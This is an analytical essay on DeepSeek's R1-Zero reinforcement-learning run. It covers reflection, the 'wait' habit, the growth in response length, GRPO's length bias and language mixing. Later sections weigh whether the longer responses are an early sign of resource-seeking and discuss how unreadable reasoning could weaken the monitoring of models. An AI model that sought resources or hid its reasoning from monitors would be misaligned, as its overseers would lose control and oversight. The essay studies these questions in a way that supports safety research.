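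To test this, the researchers generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have been trained on. On these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Correct rewards produced steady gains that went beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's ceiling. This is evidence against pure selection, though perhaps weak evidence, because elsewhere in the paper they estimate a model's ceiling from 16 attempts, and many of the base models tested by Yue and colleagues needed far more than that to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

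The prompt also inflated the gains. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template. Compared with the no-template score, random rewards, which brought the model to 70.8%, added about 2 points, and correct rewards added about 10. (The two teams' test settings may differ slightly, so these figures are rough.) Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training.

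Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) don't accept contamination as the full explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they report that random rewards also helped some Llama models and QwQ, another Qwen model. They calculate that clipping is too weak to teach a model anything directly, but think it makes the model's output more uniform, which helps in some conditions and not in others. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any improvement in capability.

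Correct rewards seem to have done more than select among behaviors the base model already had. As training on them continued, Qwen's use of code rose and then gradually fell, while its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real.

### What selection would mean for the claim

The evidence suggests that outcome rewards mostly select among abilities the base model already has when training is short and pretraining covered the subject well, and that they can create new abilities when training is longer or the tasks are less familiar from pretraining. R1-Zero could fit either description, because DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, far longer than in most of these experiments, but mainly on mathematics and programming, which pretraining had covered extensively.

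If training mostly selected among behaviors the base model already had, then it created less than it first appeared to, and there is less reason to fear that rewarding correct answers will produce strategies unlike anything people have written. That would lend some support to the view that AI systems have no aims beyond the ones they were given.

Attributing R1-Zero's tendencies to its base model does not help the authorship claim, because they would then come largely from 14.8 trillion tokens that nobody wrote as a specification. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces even a small habit, reasoning models' use of the word "wait", mostly to training text. OpenAI trained its models to answer in ways that suited its own products, and some of those choices may have reached R1-Zero through web pages containing the models' answers, without OpenAI or DeepSeek deciding that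 they should.

Developers choose the pre-training text, and a defender could count that choice as part of the design. When Liu and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra pre-training on mathematics, reinforcement learning could then take it further, so a developer who wants more of an ability can supply more of the relevant text. But developers control the text only broadly. DeepSeek could decide to use web pages and e-books, but nobody could read them all, and the text included many answers from OpenAI models that DeepSeek says it had not set out to collect.

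The distinction between selection and creation also matters less for tendencies than for abilities. A habit that appears in one response in 1,000 is hardly a tendency. If training raises its frequency to nine in ten, users will see different behavior, even though pass@k would show that the base model was already capable of it.

The distinction matters more for the correction claim. If rewards only amplify what is already there, developers can look for unwanted habits before training by sampling the base model many times. They would need about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a habit that appears in one response in 1,000. That is practical, though someone would still have to recognise the habit as a problem. If rewards can also create abilities by combining old ones, this check could miss them. Sampling Yuan and colleagues' starting model would have shown that it knew the separate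 functions, but not that it would learn to chain them.

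## Why the model began to recheck its own work

R1-Zero's best-known behavior is reflection, in which the model rechecks, questions or restarts earlier steps in its chain of thought. DeepSeek did not reward reflection and deliberately avoided promoting it, but reflection became more common during training. DeepSeek presented this as the model developing a strategy by itself. Other researchers later found the same behavior in the base model.

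### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* prints part of a response that an intermediate version of the model wrote during training. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The paper omits some text here. The model then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", writes that it will rework the problem step by step, and returns to the original equation.

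DeepSeek comments that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone" and that this was an aha moment for the researchers as well. The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The equation the model had reached before it stopped is correct, and the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the old one did. The printed text ends before the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the model had made a mistake in the omitted part or starting again helped. The passage does show that the model sometimes interrupted its own derivation and restarted it, although nobody had shown it how during reinforcement learning.

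According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek reduced the anthropomorphizing in its descriptions after peer reviewers commented on it. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* still says that the passage let the researchers witness "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". The reviewers' concern matters because a phrase like "aha moment" suggests that the model had an insight and reported it. People also write this phrase when they work through problems, so a model trained on their text could produce it without any insight.

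### What the word counts show

To measure the change over the whole run, DeepSeek merged three experts' suggestions into a list of ten words that signal reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". DeepSeek reports that the model's use of these words rose 5- to 7-fold from the start of training.

Counting words is easy, and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only vocabulary. "But" and "however" introduce contrasts of every kind, and "evaluate" is an ordinary verb in mathematics. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for a multiple of 23 by trying one value after another. It describes its method as increasing k and "check again", which here means testing the next value, not rechecking earlier work. A model can also recheck a step without using any of the ten words.

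Another problem with the 5- to 7-fold rise, as Kou and colleagues point out, is that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for response length, and R1-Zero's responses became much longer. When Liu and colleagues gave the same mathematics questions to the base model and the finished R1-Zero, R1-Zero's correct responses were on average 8.0 times as long as the base model's, and its incorrect ones 7.9 times as long. If the same ratio held for the responses in which DeepSeek counted words, the ten words together became no more common per line of text, and perhaps slightly less common. This comparison is rough, since the two teams may have used different questions and different stages of training, but the rise may mostly reflect longer responses.

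DeepSeek found that the word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent in bursts after step 8,000 (DeepSeek also raised the cap on response length at step 8,200). Longer responses can't explain this change, because an eightfold increase in length would turn almost no uses into very few. The pattern is DeepSeek's best evidence for its conclusion that the model learned particular forms of reflection at particular stages.

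### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Several teams had found reflection in the smaller base models used to imitate R1-Zero, but R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is far larger. Liu and colleagues ran that model on their own machines and gave it 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, using DeepSeek's prompt template for R1-Zero. They looked for reflection in eight responses to each question.

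The study used two detectors of reflection together because each made mistakes. One searched for a short list of phrases such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". The list omitted "wait" because it produced too many false positives. The other detector was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each response revisited or questioned its own steps. It could catch reflection that used none of the listed phrases, but it sometimes labeled a long solution as reflection when the solution only moved from one candidate to the next.

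By this measure, DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one response, about Pascal's triangle, the base model writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it suggests checking for an error and verifying the conditions of the problem. A third contains "Aha!", but there the model has found a useful identity and is not rechecking its work.

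These examples show that the habit existed before reinforcement learning, but not that it was common. Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of the eight responses did. If only 2% of a model's responses contained reflection, about 15% of questions would be counted. They also found that reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model. So DeepSeek was right that training increased the habit, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training created it.

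The awkward silence is a clue to where the habit came from, because it reads like a joke in an online discussion and has no obvious use in a calculation. Liu and colleagues also found that families of models tend to use different phrases, and they suspect that differences in the pre-training text are responsible. Meta's Llama models often write "think again", while DeepSeek's never wrote "re-evaluate" or "verify again" in these tests.

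### Whether rechecking helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection made the finished R1-Zero's answers more accurate, which could explain why it spread. They took the questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, collected 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of the responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

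Rechecking may still be useful. A model may be more likely to recheck when an attempt has already gone wrong, just as people are more likely to see a doctor when they are ill. Rechecking could correct some of those attempts and still leave the group with mediocre average accuracy. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to take identical half-finished solutions and make the model recheck in some and carry on in others. Liu and colleagues add that reflection may have helped the model explore during training even where it does not raise accuracy afterwards.

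GRPO, however, responds to the plain correlation, which Liu and colleagues' comparison comes close to measuring. Their result suggests that by the end of training, GRPO would have put little or no pressure on the model to reflect more often on roughly half of these questions. The pressure could have been stronger earlier in the run or on harder problems.

### Following one word through other models' histories

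Writing in October 2026, Kou and colleagues asked when models start using the word "wait". They measured how often 120 models wrote it, from unfinished base models to released reasoning models, mostly on problems from MATH-500. Unlike DeepSeek, they divided their counts by the amount of text.

Their main result concerns 18 zero-RL runs from base models that hardly ever used the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the model still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, learned to answer 91.4% of the problems and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves on Qwen's mathematics models, similar expressions such as "hmm" or "hold on" did not replace it.

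The following table compares some of these runs with other ways of training a model.

| Model and stage of training | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | below 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
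| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to imitate R1's chains of thought | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

(The base scores are partly a matter of prompting. Open-Reasoner-Zero's starting model did especially badly with the template used here.)

OLMo-3 is the most informative case because the Allen Institute for AI published copies of the model from every stage of its training. The word "wait" was rare after ordinary pre-training. It became a hundred times more common in mid-training, a later stage in which developers switch to a smaller, more selective mix of text. The mix for OLMo-3 included chains of thought from reasoning models, which the institute had added to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Zero-RL then made the word two and a half times as common as it was after mid-training.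 Someone who looked only at this last stage would have seen a curve rather like DeepSeek's and might have attributed the whole habit to the reward.

Thirteen of the 14 models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces also began using the word, which they had not used before. Models seem to pick up the habit reliably through imitation but very unreliably through zero-RL.

The one exception among the 18 runs began with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, it used the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, in phrases like "Wait, there's a discrepancy here". Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, since Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text. But when the same recipe was applied to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the word's frequency ended up just under their threshold, so a suitable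 base model doesn't guarantee the outcome.

### Whether the word still does its job

A model can write "wait" more often because it checks its work more often, or because the word has become a verbal tic. To distinguish these explanations, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

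Before zero-RL, the model did so after 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. False alarms increased, but responses to real errors increased by much more. The researchers had predicted that the word would instead lose its connection with errors as it became more common. This is probably the best available evidence that outcome rewards can improve rechecking as well as make the words for it more frequent, though it covers only one model and one simple kind of mistake.

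Some uses of "wait" were only verbal tics. On one problem that OLMo-3 solved both before and after training, the word appeared 10 times in the base model's solution and 36 times in the trained model's, which was only somewhat longer. The base model had used it to question its work ("Wait, is that correct?"), whereas the trained model used it to introduce a trivial restatement ("Wait, 2 is 2/1").

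A small human check also suggests that actual revision increased. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training labelled 60 sentences without knowing which version of OLMo-3 had written them. After weighting, the share of sentences labelled as revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, though the margin of error for the later figure was wide (4.4% to 36.0%). When a language model labelled the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it counted revisions in the base model's text that the annotators did not. This disagreement should lower confidence in any estimate of reflection that depends on an AI judge. Liu and colleagues' estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because they also required a match with their list of phrases.

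### How far these results apply to DeepSeek

Kou and colleagues studied some models that learned from R1's chains of thought, but not R1-Zero or DeepSeek-V3-Base. The 18 runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's has 671 billion, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning at the largest scale remains untested. They also acknowledge that a model can reflect without writing "wait".

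They registered six hypotheses in advance, mostly about how the word's form and meaning would change. Three failed, one test was inconclusive, and they did not test the other two. They formed a seventh hypothesis, that zero-RL rarely introduces the word, after seeing their first runs. They then registered a replication on a larger model, which confirmed it. The result also holds under different thresholds and counting rules, so it is probably sound for models like the ones they tested.

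This is compatible with DeepSeek's curve, in which "wait" was nearly absent when R1-Zero's training began and frequent when it ended. The word was already available, since Liu and colleagues saw R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, write it. R1-Zero therefore looks more like the exception, where training made a very rare word common, than like the 17 runs in which the word stayed rare.

The length of training may explain much of the difference. The zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues carried out themselves lasted 400 steps. R1-Zero ran for 10,400, and DeepSeek saw almost no use of "wait" in the first few thousand. If someone had stopped R1-Zero at step 400, it would have counted as another run that raised accuracy without the word. (A step can involve very different amounts of training in different projects, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

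It would also explain why the change looked so sudden. GRPO can reinforce a word only in responses that contain it, so a rare word is reinforced rarely at first and more often as it spreads. If the base model writes a word once in a million tokens and its frequency doubles every 600 steps, the word appears about 0.13 times per 1,000 tokens at step 4,200, which is hardly noticeable on a graph. At step 8,400 it appears about 16 times per 1,000, somewhat more than the 12.68 in the table for OLMo-3 after zero-RL. The graph would look as if the model had suddenly discovered the word, even though the growth rate never changed. R1-Zero's curve therefore does not require a moment of discovery, but nobody has shown that it arose like this, and the higher cap on length may have contributed.

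The choice of algorithm matters as well. When Kou and colleagues trained OLMo-3's base model with their own version of GRPO, and no penalty for drifting from that model, the use of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting rate after 400 steps. In the Allen Institute's run from the same base model, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting rate by the same step. They don't know which difference between the recipes was responsible. Clipping, which MiniMax's engineers blamed for holding back words like "Wait", may be another factor. If DeepSeek's clipping limit for R1-Zero was as loose as the one it reports for R1, rare words may have had an unusually good chance of becoming more common.

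### A useful method that people had already written down

The most reassuring explanation is that rechecking is good practice, that people do it in writing, and that a model trained on their writing learned to do it more often when correct answers earned a reward. On this view, the "aha moment" is neither mysterious nor alarming, and the model has not acquired a new purpose, just as a student doesn't acquire one when she starts checking her homework because the teacher marks only the answers.

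Most of the evidence favours this account. The base model already had the habit of rechecking, including mannerisms that seem copied from human conversation. In OLMo-3, where researchers could follow the whole history, the word came from training text and the reward amplified it. After training, the model noticed planted errors more reliably. DeepSeek presumably wanted rechecking, since it intended to train a model that reasons well.

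The main opposing claim comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. The paper reports that the model "spontaneously develops" several habits, including self-verification and a human-like tone, and concludes that scale makes hand-designed reasoning methods redundant. This model is larger than DeepSeek's and far larger than any in the 18 runs, so the result deserves some weight.

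But Tang and colleagues' description of their method supports a modest reading of "spontaneously". They gave the model no human examples of self-verification during this training, but it doesn't follow that the model invented it. They say that reasoning tokens have very low probabilities in the base model, which implies that it could already produce them, and they describe the early phase of training as one that "unlocks dormant pathways". They chose an update rule designed to amplify those rare tokens aggressively, and a way of adding up the loss that gave longer correct responses more influence. After the first stage, they fine-tuned the base model on the shortest correct solutions from its trained version, with the redundant parts removed.

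The same distinction applies to R1-Zero. During reinforcement learning, nobody demonstrated rechecking to it or rewarded it for rechecking, but it could still have inherited the habit from people. A clean test will be harder on newer models because developers now include reasoning traces in pre-training. Two recent base models whose developers did this, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens before any reinforcement learning.

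Rechecking is weak evidence against the claim that AI systems have no aims beyond those they received. It helps a model get the right answer, which is what the model is rewarded for.

This weakens the claim that AI objectives are set by design. DeepSeek wrote a rule about answers, and training with it changed how the model worked. The change was welcome because checking usually helps produce correct answers, but GRPO does not distinguish welcome habits from unwelcome ones, so a model can also learn to make pointless checks, such as rechecking that 2 equals 2/1.

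An experiment by Kou and colleagues bears on the correction claim. They deliberately trained the habit into a small Qwen model by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. Then they applied their usual zero-RL recipe. After 400 steps, the model did not write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they allowed longer responses, so the length limit was not the reason.

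Ordinary training completely removed a conspicuous habit and the model still improved, which gives the correction claim some support. But the researchers had not been trying to remove the habit, and had registered a prediction that reinforcement learning would make the word more common.

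## Why its reasoning grew longer

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its scores rose. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that their average length on the training questions climbed steadily throughout the run. Liu and colleagues measured an eightfold increase, roughly the difference between a paragraph and two pages.

The reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek describes the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", meaning the model learned to reason for longer because this worked better. That may be partly right, but there are two other possible causes. DeepSeek's engineers raised the limit on response length during the run, and the training formula may have favoured long responses whether or not they were better.

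### The limit on length

For the first 8,200 steps, R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per response. DeepSeek then doubled the limit to 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a "significant jump" in both length and performance at that point and attributes it to the new limit, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with the word "solely".

A response that reaches the length limit usually stops before giving an answer, so it gets no accuracy reward. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cliff* that GRPO therefore discourages such responses almost every time, which holds length down. The limit acted as a length penalty that DeepSeek set and later relaxed.

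Part of the jump could have happened without any change in the model's behavior. Before step 8,200, a response that needed 50,000 tokens to solve a problem would have been cut off at 32,768 and counted as a failure, while afterwards it would have run to its full length and counted as a success. If 5% of responses had been reaching the old limit (an invented figure) and all of them now ran to the new one, the average would have risen at once by about 1,640 tokens. But the limit can't explain the growth before step 8,200, because it had not yet changed.

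The choice of algorithm also allowed responses to grow longer. Both PPO and GRPO penalise a model for drifting from its reference model, but PPO usually subtracts that penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty. DeepSeek notes that this may stop responses from lengthening. GRPO avoids the problem by handling the penalty separately from the reward.

### Evidence that longer work helps

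DeepSeek's best evidence that long reasoning is useful comes from R1, the later model. R1 solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Taking GPT-4o's most common answer out of 64 attempts raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, still below R1's. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model can go back and correct itself within a long chain of thought, whereas separate attempts cannot build on one another. This is plausible, but R1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides the length of their reasoning. R1 also learned partly from worked examples, and DeepSeek deliberately included short ones for simple sums such as 5 + 4, so R1's brevity on very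 easy questions is partly imitation.

A better comparison follows a single model through training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compares the responses of DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a model that judges other models' answers, before and after reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The responses lengthened most on reasoning tasks, where accuracy also improved greatly. They barely lengthened on ordinary chat and became slightly shorter on safety questions. If this kind of training simply pushed models to write more, the responses should have lengthened on all of these tasks.

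Responses can also grow longer without improving. Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their responses grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

### Dividing the penalty by the length

Liu and colleagues found a possible cause in the formula for GRPO. As they write it, the algorithm divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a long response counts for less than a token in a short one.

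In the earlier example, 4 of the 16 responses were correct. Each correct response had an advantage (its score relative to the group) of +1.73, and each wrong one had an advantage of −0.58. The table shows the push on each token, in thousandths.

| Response | 1,000 tokens long | 4,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.145 |

Training penalises a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens a quarter as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000, so it favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, it encourages the short ones more strongly. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes that training only on correct responses would favour shorter output, and training only on wrong ones would favour longer output.

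GRPO trains on correct and wrong responses at once, and the effects may cancel. Suppose half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones are 1,000 tokens long. The upward and downward pushes on these short responses then cancel, as they do for any habit equally common in correct and wrong responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that correct and wrong responses usually balance in GRPO, so the bias has no very significant effect there, although it matters more in a related algorithm, GSPO.

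### What the corrected algorithm did

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the bias by removing it. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with each algorithm.

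Under both algorithms, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. They kept lengthening under GRPO after the reward began to rise more slowly, but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers than GRPO without losing accuracy. The team saw a similar difference in length with a Llama model that had extra pre-training in mathematics. With GRPO, that model's responses became longer and more accurate at the same time, and an observer could easily have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length.

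So the formula seems to matter in practice, despite the argument about balance. But removing the bias did not eliminate all the growth. *λ-GRPO* (2025) also claims that Dr. GRPO only partly fixes the problem, though it promotes a rival method.

Han and colleagues offer an explanation for the growth that remains. A response ends when the model produces a special stop token. Every other token in the response is a decision to continue. If all tokens carry equal weight, encouraging a response encourages one decision to stop and perhaps thousands of decisions to go on. Adding these up over a group of N responses gives a net push towards length of

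Nσ(L_correct − L_wrong)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the two Ls are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses. In the example of 16, σ is 0.433. If the correct responses average 1,200 tokens and the wrong ones 1,000, the result is about +1,386. Only the sign matters here, and it is positive only when correct responses to a question are longer than wrong ones. On this analysis, GRPO with equal weights amplifies whatever relationship between length and correctness already exists in the model's attempts.

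GRPO does not always produce long answers. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used it to train a model called MiniCPM several times, with different random seeds for the data. The average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens, although training allowed up to 10,240. These runs were short and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

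### Whether the bias affected R1-Zero

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length. Taken literally, it means R1-Zero's training did not have the bias.

There are two reasons not to take the formula literally. First, it treats each response as a unit, with a single probability and a single clipping limit, but DeepSeek warns that a low clipping limit can cut off the updates for "a significant number of tokens". This suggests that its software works token by token and that the published formula is a simplification. Second, Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by response length, even though PPO's formula, like DeepSeek's, does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm. DeepSeek describes how its training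 software packs responses together for processing, but not how it averages over their tokens.

If the bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown faster than correct ones. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, so both grew by about the same factor. This is weak evidence, because training also changed which questions the model answered correctly. The newly solved questions were probably harder and needed longer answers, which would raise the average for correct ones. Still, I think the bias is unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's growth. Liu and colleagues claim only that it may have contributed.

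The discovery also weakens the authorship claim independently of R1-Zero. Both sides agree that developers at least write the training objective. In these five programs, the objective they wrote differed from the formula they meant to implement, and it unintentionally favored long wrong answers over short ones. But outsiders found the mistake by reading the code and could fix it by changing a line, which is the kind of correction LeCun has in mind.

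### Reasoning past the point of usefulness

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that R1 typically defines the problem, works towards a first solution, and then goes back over it several times. At first it often tries a new approach when it does this, but later it tends to re-examine approaches it has already considered. The researchers call this habit rumination, and it gets in the way of exploring other approaches.

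They also found that each mathematics problem has a "sweet spot", a range of reasoning lengths at which R1 is most accurate. Accuracy falls substantially when the reasoning runs longer. This does not prove that the extra reasoning causes errors, since a model that has gone wrong may take longer to reach any answer. The researchers got stronger evidence by limiting the length of R1's reasoning, which significantly reduced computation and hardly changed accuracy. Much of the reasoning that the limit removed was therefore contributing little to accuracy.

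Asking R1 to be brief works less well. Marjanović and colleagues report that it has difficulty keeping to a token budget stated in the prompt. This is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that R1 uses more tokens on harder problems, since length can vary with difficulty even if users can't reliably control it by asking.

### Penalties for length

Developers can instead add a length penalty to the reward. In the usual approach, described in *DLER* (2025), the reward is the correctness score plus a term that falls as the response gets longer. A simpler version gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length, much as DeepSeek's limit did.

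The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model whose developers used such a penalty, comparing the length of each correct response with that of other responses to the same question. They report that this curbed overthinking and significantly shortened the output.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports more striking results, though for chat and with a learned reward model instead of a verifier. Under ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average response doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. With a reward that takes length into account, the average reached only 1,178 while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the length added under ordinary GRPO was unnecessary.

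But a crude length penalty can make GRPO discourage correct responses. This happens when the penalty lowers a correct response's reward below the group's average. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a correct response's advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that length penalties tend to make accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training. One remedy is to apply the penalty only to questions the model already often answers correctly. This suggests that models need some of the length while they are learning a task and can do without much of it afterwards.

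### An early sign of resource-seeking?

A common argument in AI safety is that computing power, money and time are useful for almost any aim, so a capable system may try to acquire them whatever its developers asked for. R1-Zero's growing responses could look like a first sign of this. Each token uses computing power, and the model learned, without being asked, to use several times as much because that helped it earn a reward.

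The comparison is partly apt, because training strengthened a useful means that nobody had specified. But R1-Zero only used the length it was allowed. DeepSeek doubled the limit, and the model had no way to raise it itself. The other evidence also fits poorly with a general tendency to accumulate resources. DeepSeek-GRM's responses became shorter where length did not help, some GRPO runs ended with very short answers, and length penalties can make responses much shorter with little loss in performance.

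The evidence suggests that responses grew mainly because longer attempts were more often correct and GRPO amplified the difference. The formula and habit seem to have added some extra length. Treating the growth as only a by-product of the formula, removable with a small change, is also too simple, since responses still grew under Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek may never have used the biased formula.

If DeepSeek kept its training records, it could test part of this by checking whether the correct responses to each question were longer than the wrong ones. If they were not, and length grew anyway, the weighting of tokens would be the likelier cause. Repeating the run with Dr. GRPO would be a more direct test. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero at about $202,000, which a large laboratory could afford.

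Neither test would rule out resource-seeking. To do that, researchers would have to let a trained model raise its token limit when it has no use for more tokens. They could choose questions that the model reliably answers in 1,000 tokens and offer it a tool that raises the limit but slightly reduces its reward. A model that had only learned that long work helps on hard problems should soon stop using the tool. If it kept raising its limit despite the lower reward, and did the same with other resources it did not need, such as memory or processor time, the case for resource-seeking would be much stronger.

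## Mixed languages and hard-to-read reasoning

R1-Zero began to recheck its work, reason at greater length, and sometimes combine English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, though nobody had asked for any of these changes. DeepSeek was pleased with the first two but clearly did not want the third. *DeepSeek-R1* lists language mixing, along with poor readability, among the problems that led the company to build R1.

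DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. That explains why R1-Zero could write in both, but not why it used both on the same problem. Most books and web pages keep to one language, so a model that imitates them should usually do the same. Once reinforcement learning began, though, switching languages carried no penalty.

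### A reward for keeping to one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The target language is presumably the language of the question. A chain of thought with 50 of its 1,000 words in another language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

The new reward rarely competes with the reward for accuracy. If the question is in English, a correct, well-formatted response with a tenth of its words in Chinese scores 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, while a wrong response that is also well formatted and entirely in English scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. GRPO would therefore still favour the correct response.

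But when all 16 responses to a question are correct, language may be the only thing that distinguishes them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If 15 responses are entirely in English and one has 2% Chinese words, the mixed response gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 correct ones. The language reward therefore has its clearest effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, where the accuracy reward is the same for every response.

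To test the effects of the language consistency reward, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned from examples DeepSeek prepared while building R1. Its language consistency remained stable with the reward but gradually deteriorated without it. The two runs performed comparably on the mathematics benchmark, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

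DeepSeek had already trained this model on worked examples, chosen partly for their readable, conversational style. Outcome-based training then made the model less likely to keep to one language.

### How a slight loss became an alarm

Billy Perrigo's TIME article *DeepSeek's Hidden AI Safety Warning* (2025) described language switching in R1-Zero, an early version of R1. Perrigo wrote that when researchers forced the model to stick to one language, "the system's ability to solve the same problems would diminish."

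DeepSeek reports comparing training with and without the language reward on a much smaller distilled model, not on R1-Zero. The distilled model did about as well at mathematics either way. The mistake is easy to make because the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions only "a slight degradation in the model's performance" and leaves the details to a supplement. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) make a similar mistake in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* when they say that discouraging language mixing in R1 itself reduced its accuracy.

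Perrigo's main concern is the training method rather than the language switching, which he says "is not by itself cause for alarm". The method rewards correct answers however incomprehensible the reasoning is, and the researchers he spoke to worried that it might eventually produce reasoning that nobody can follow. Sam Bowman, who leads a research department at Anthropic, told him that developers who gave up legibility would lose a way to monitor their models.

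Jeremie Harris, the head of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, went further and said that DeepSeek and Meta had both shown that "human legibility imposes a tax" on performance. In December 2024, Meta researchers had built a model that reasoned in strings of numbers taken from its own internal state, and it did better on some logic problems than models that reasoned in words. In DeepSeek's experiment, legibility slightly reduced performance in coding and made roughly no difference in mathematics. Harris's claim therefore rests mostly on Meta's model, which reasoned without words because engineers designed it to, not because a reward led it to.

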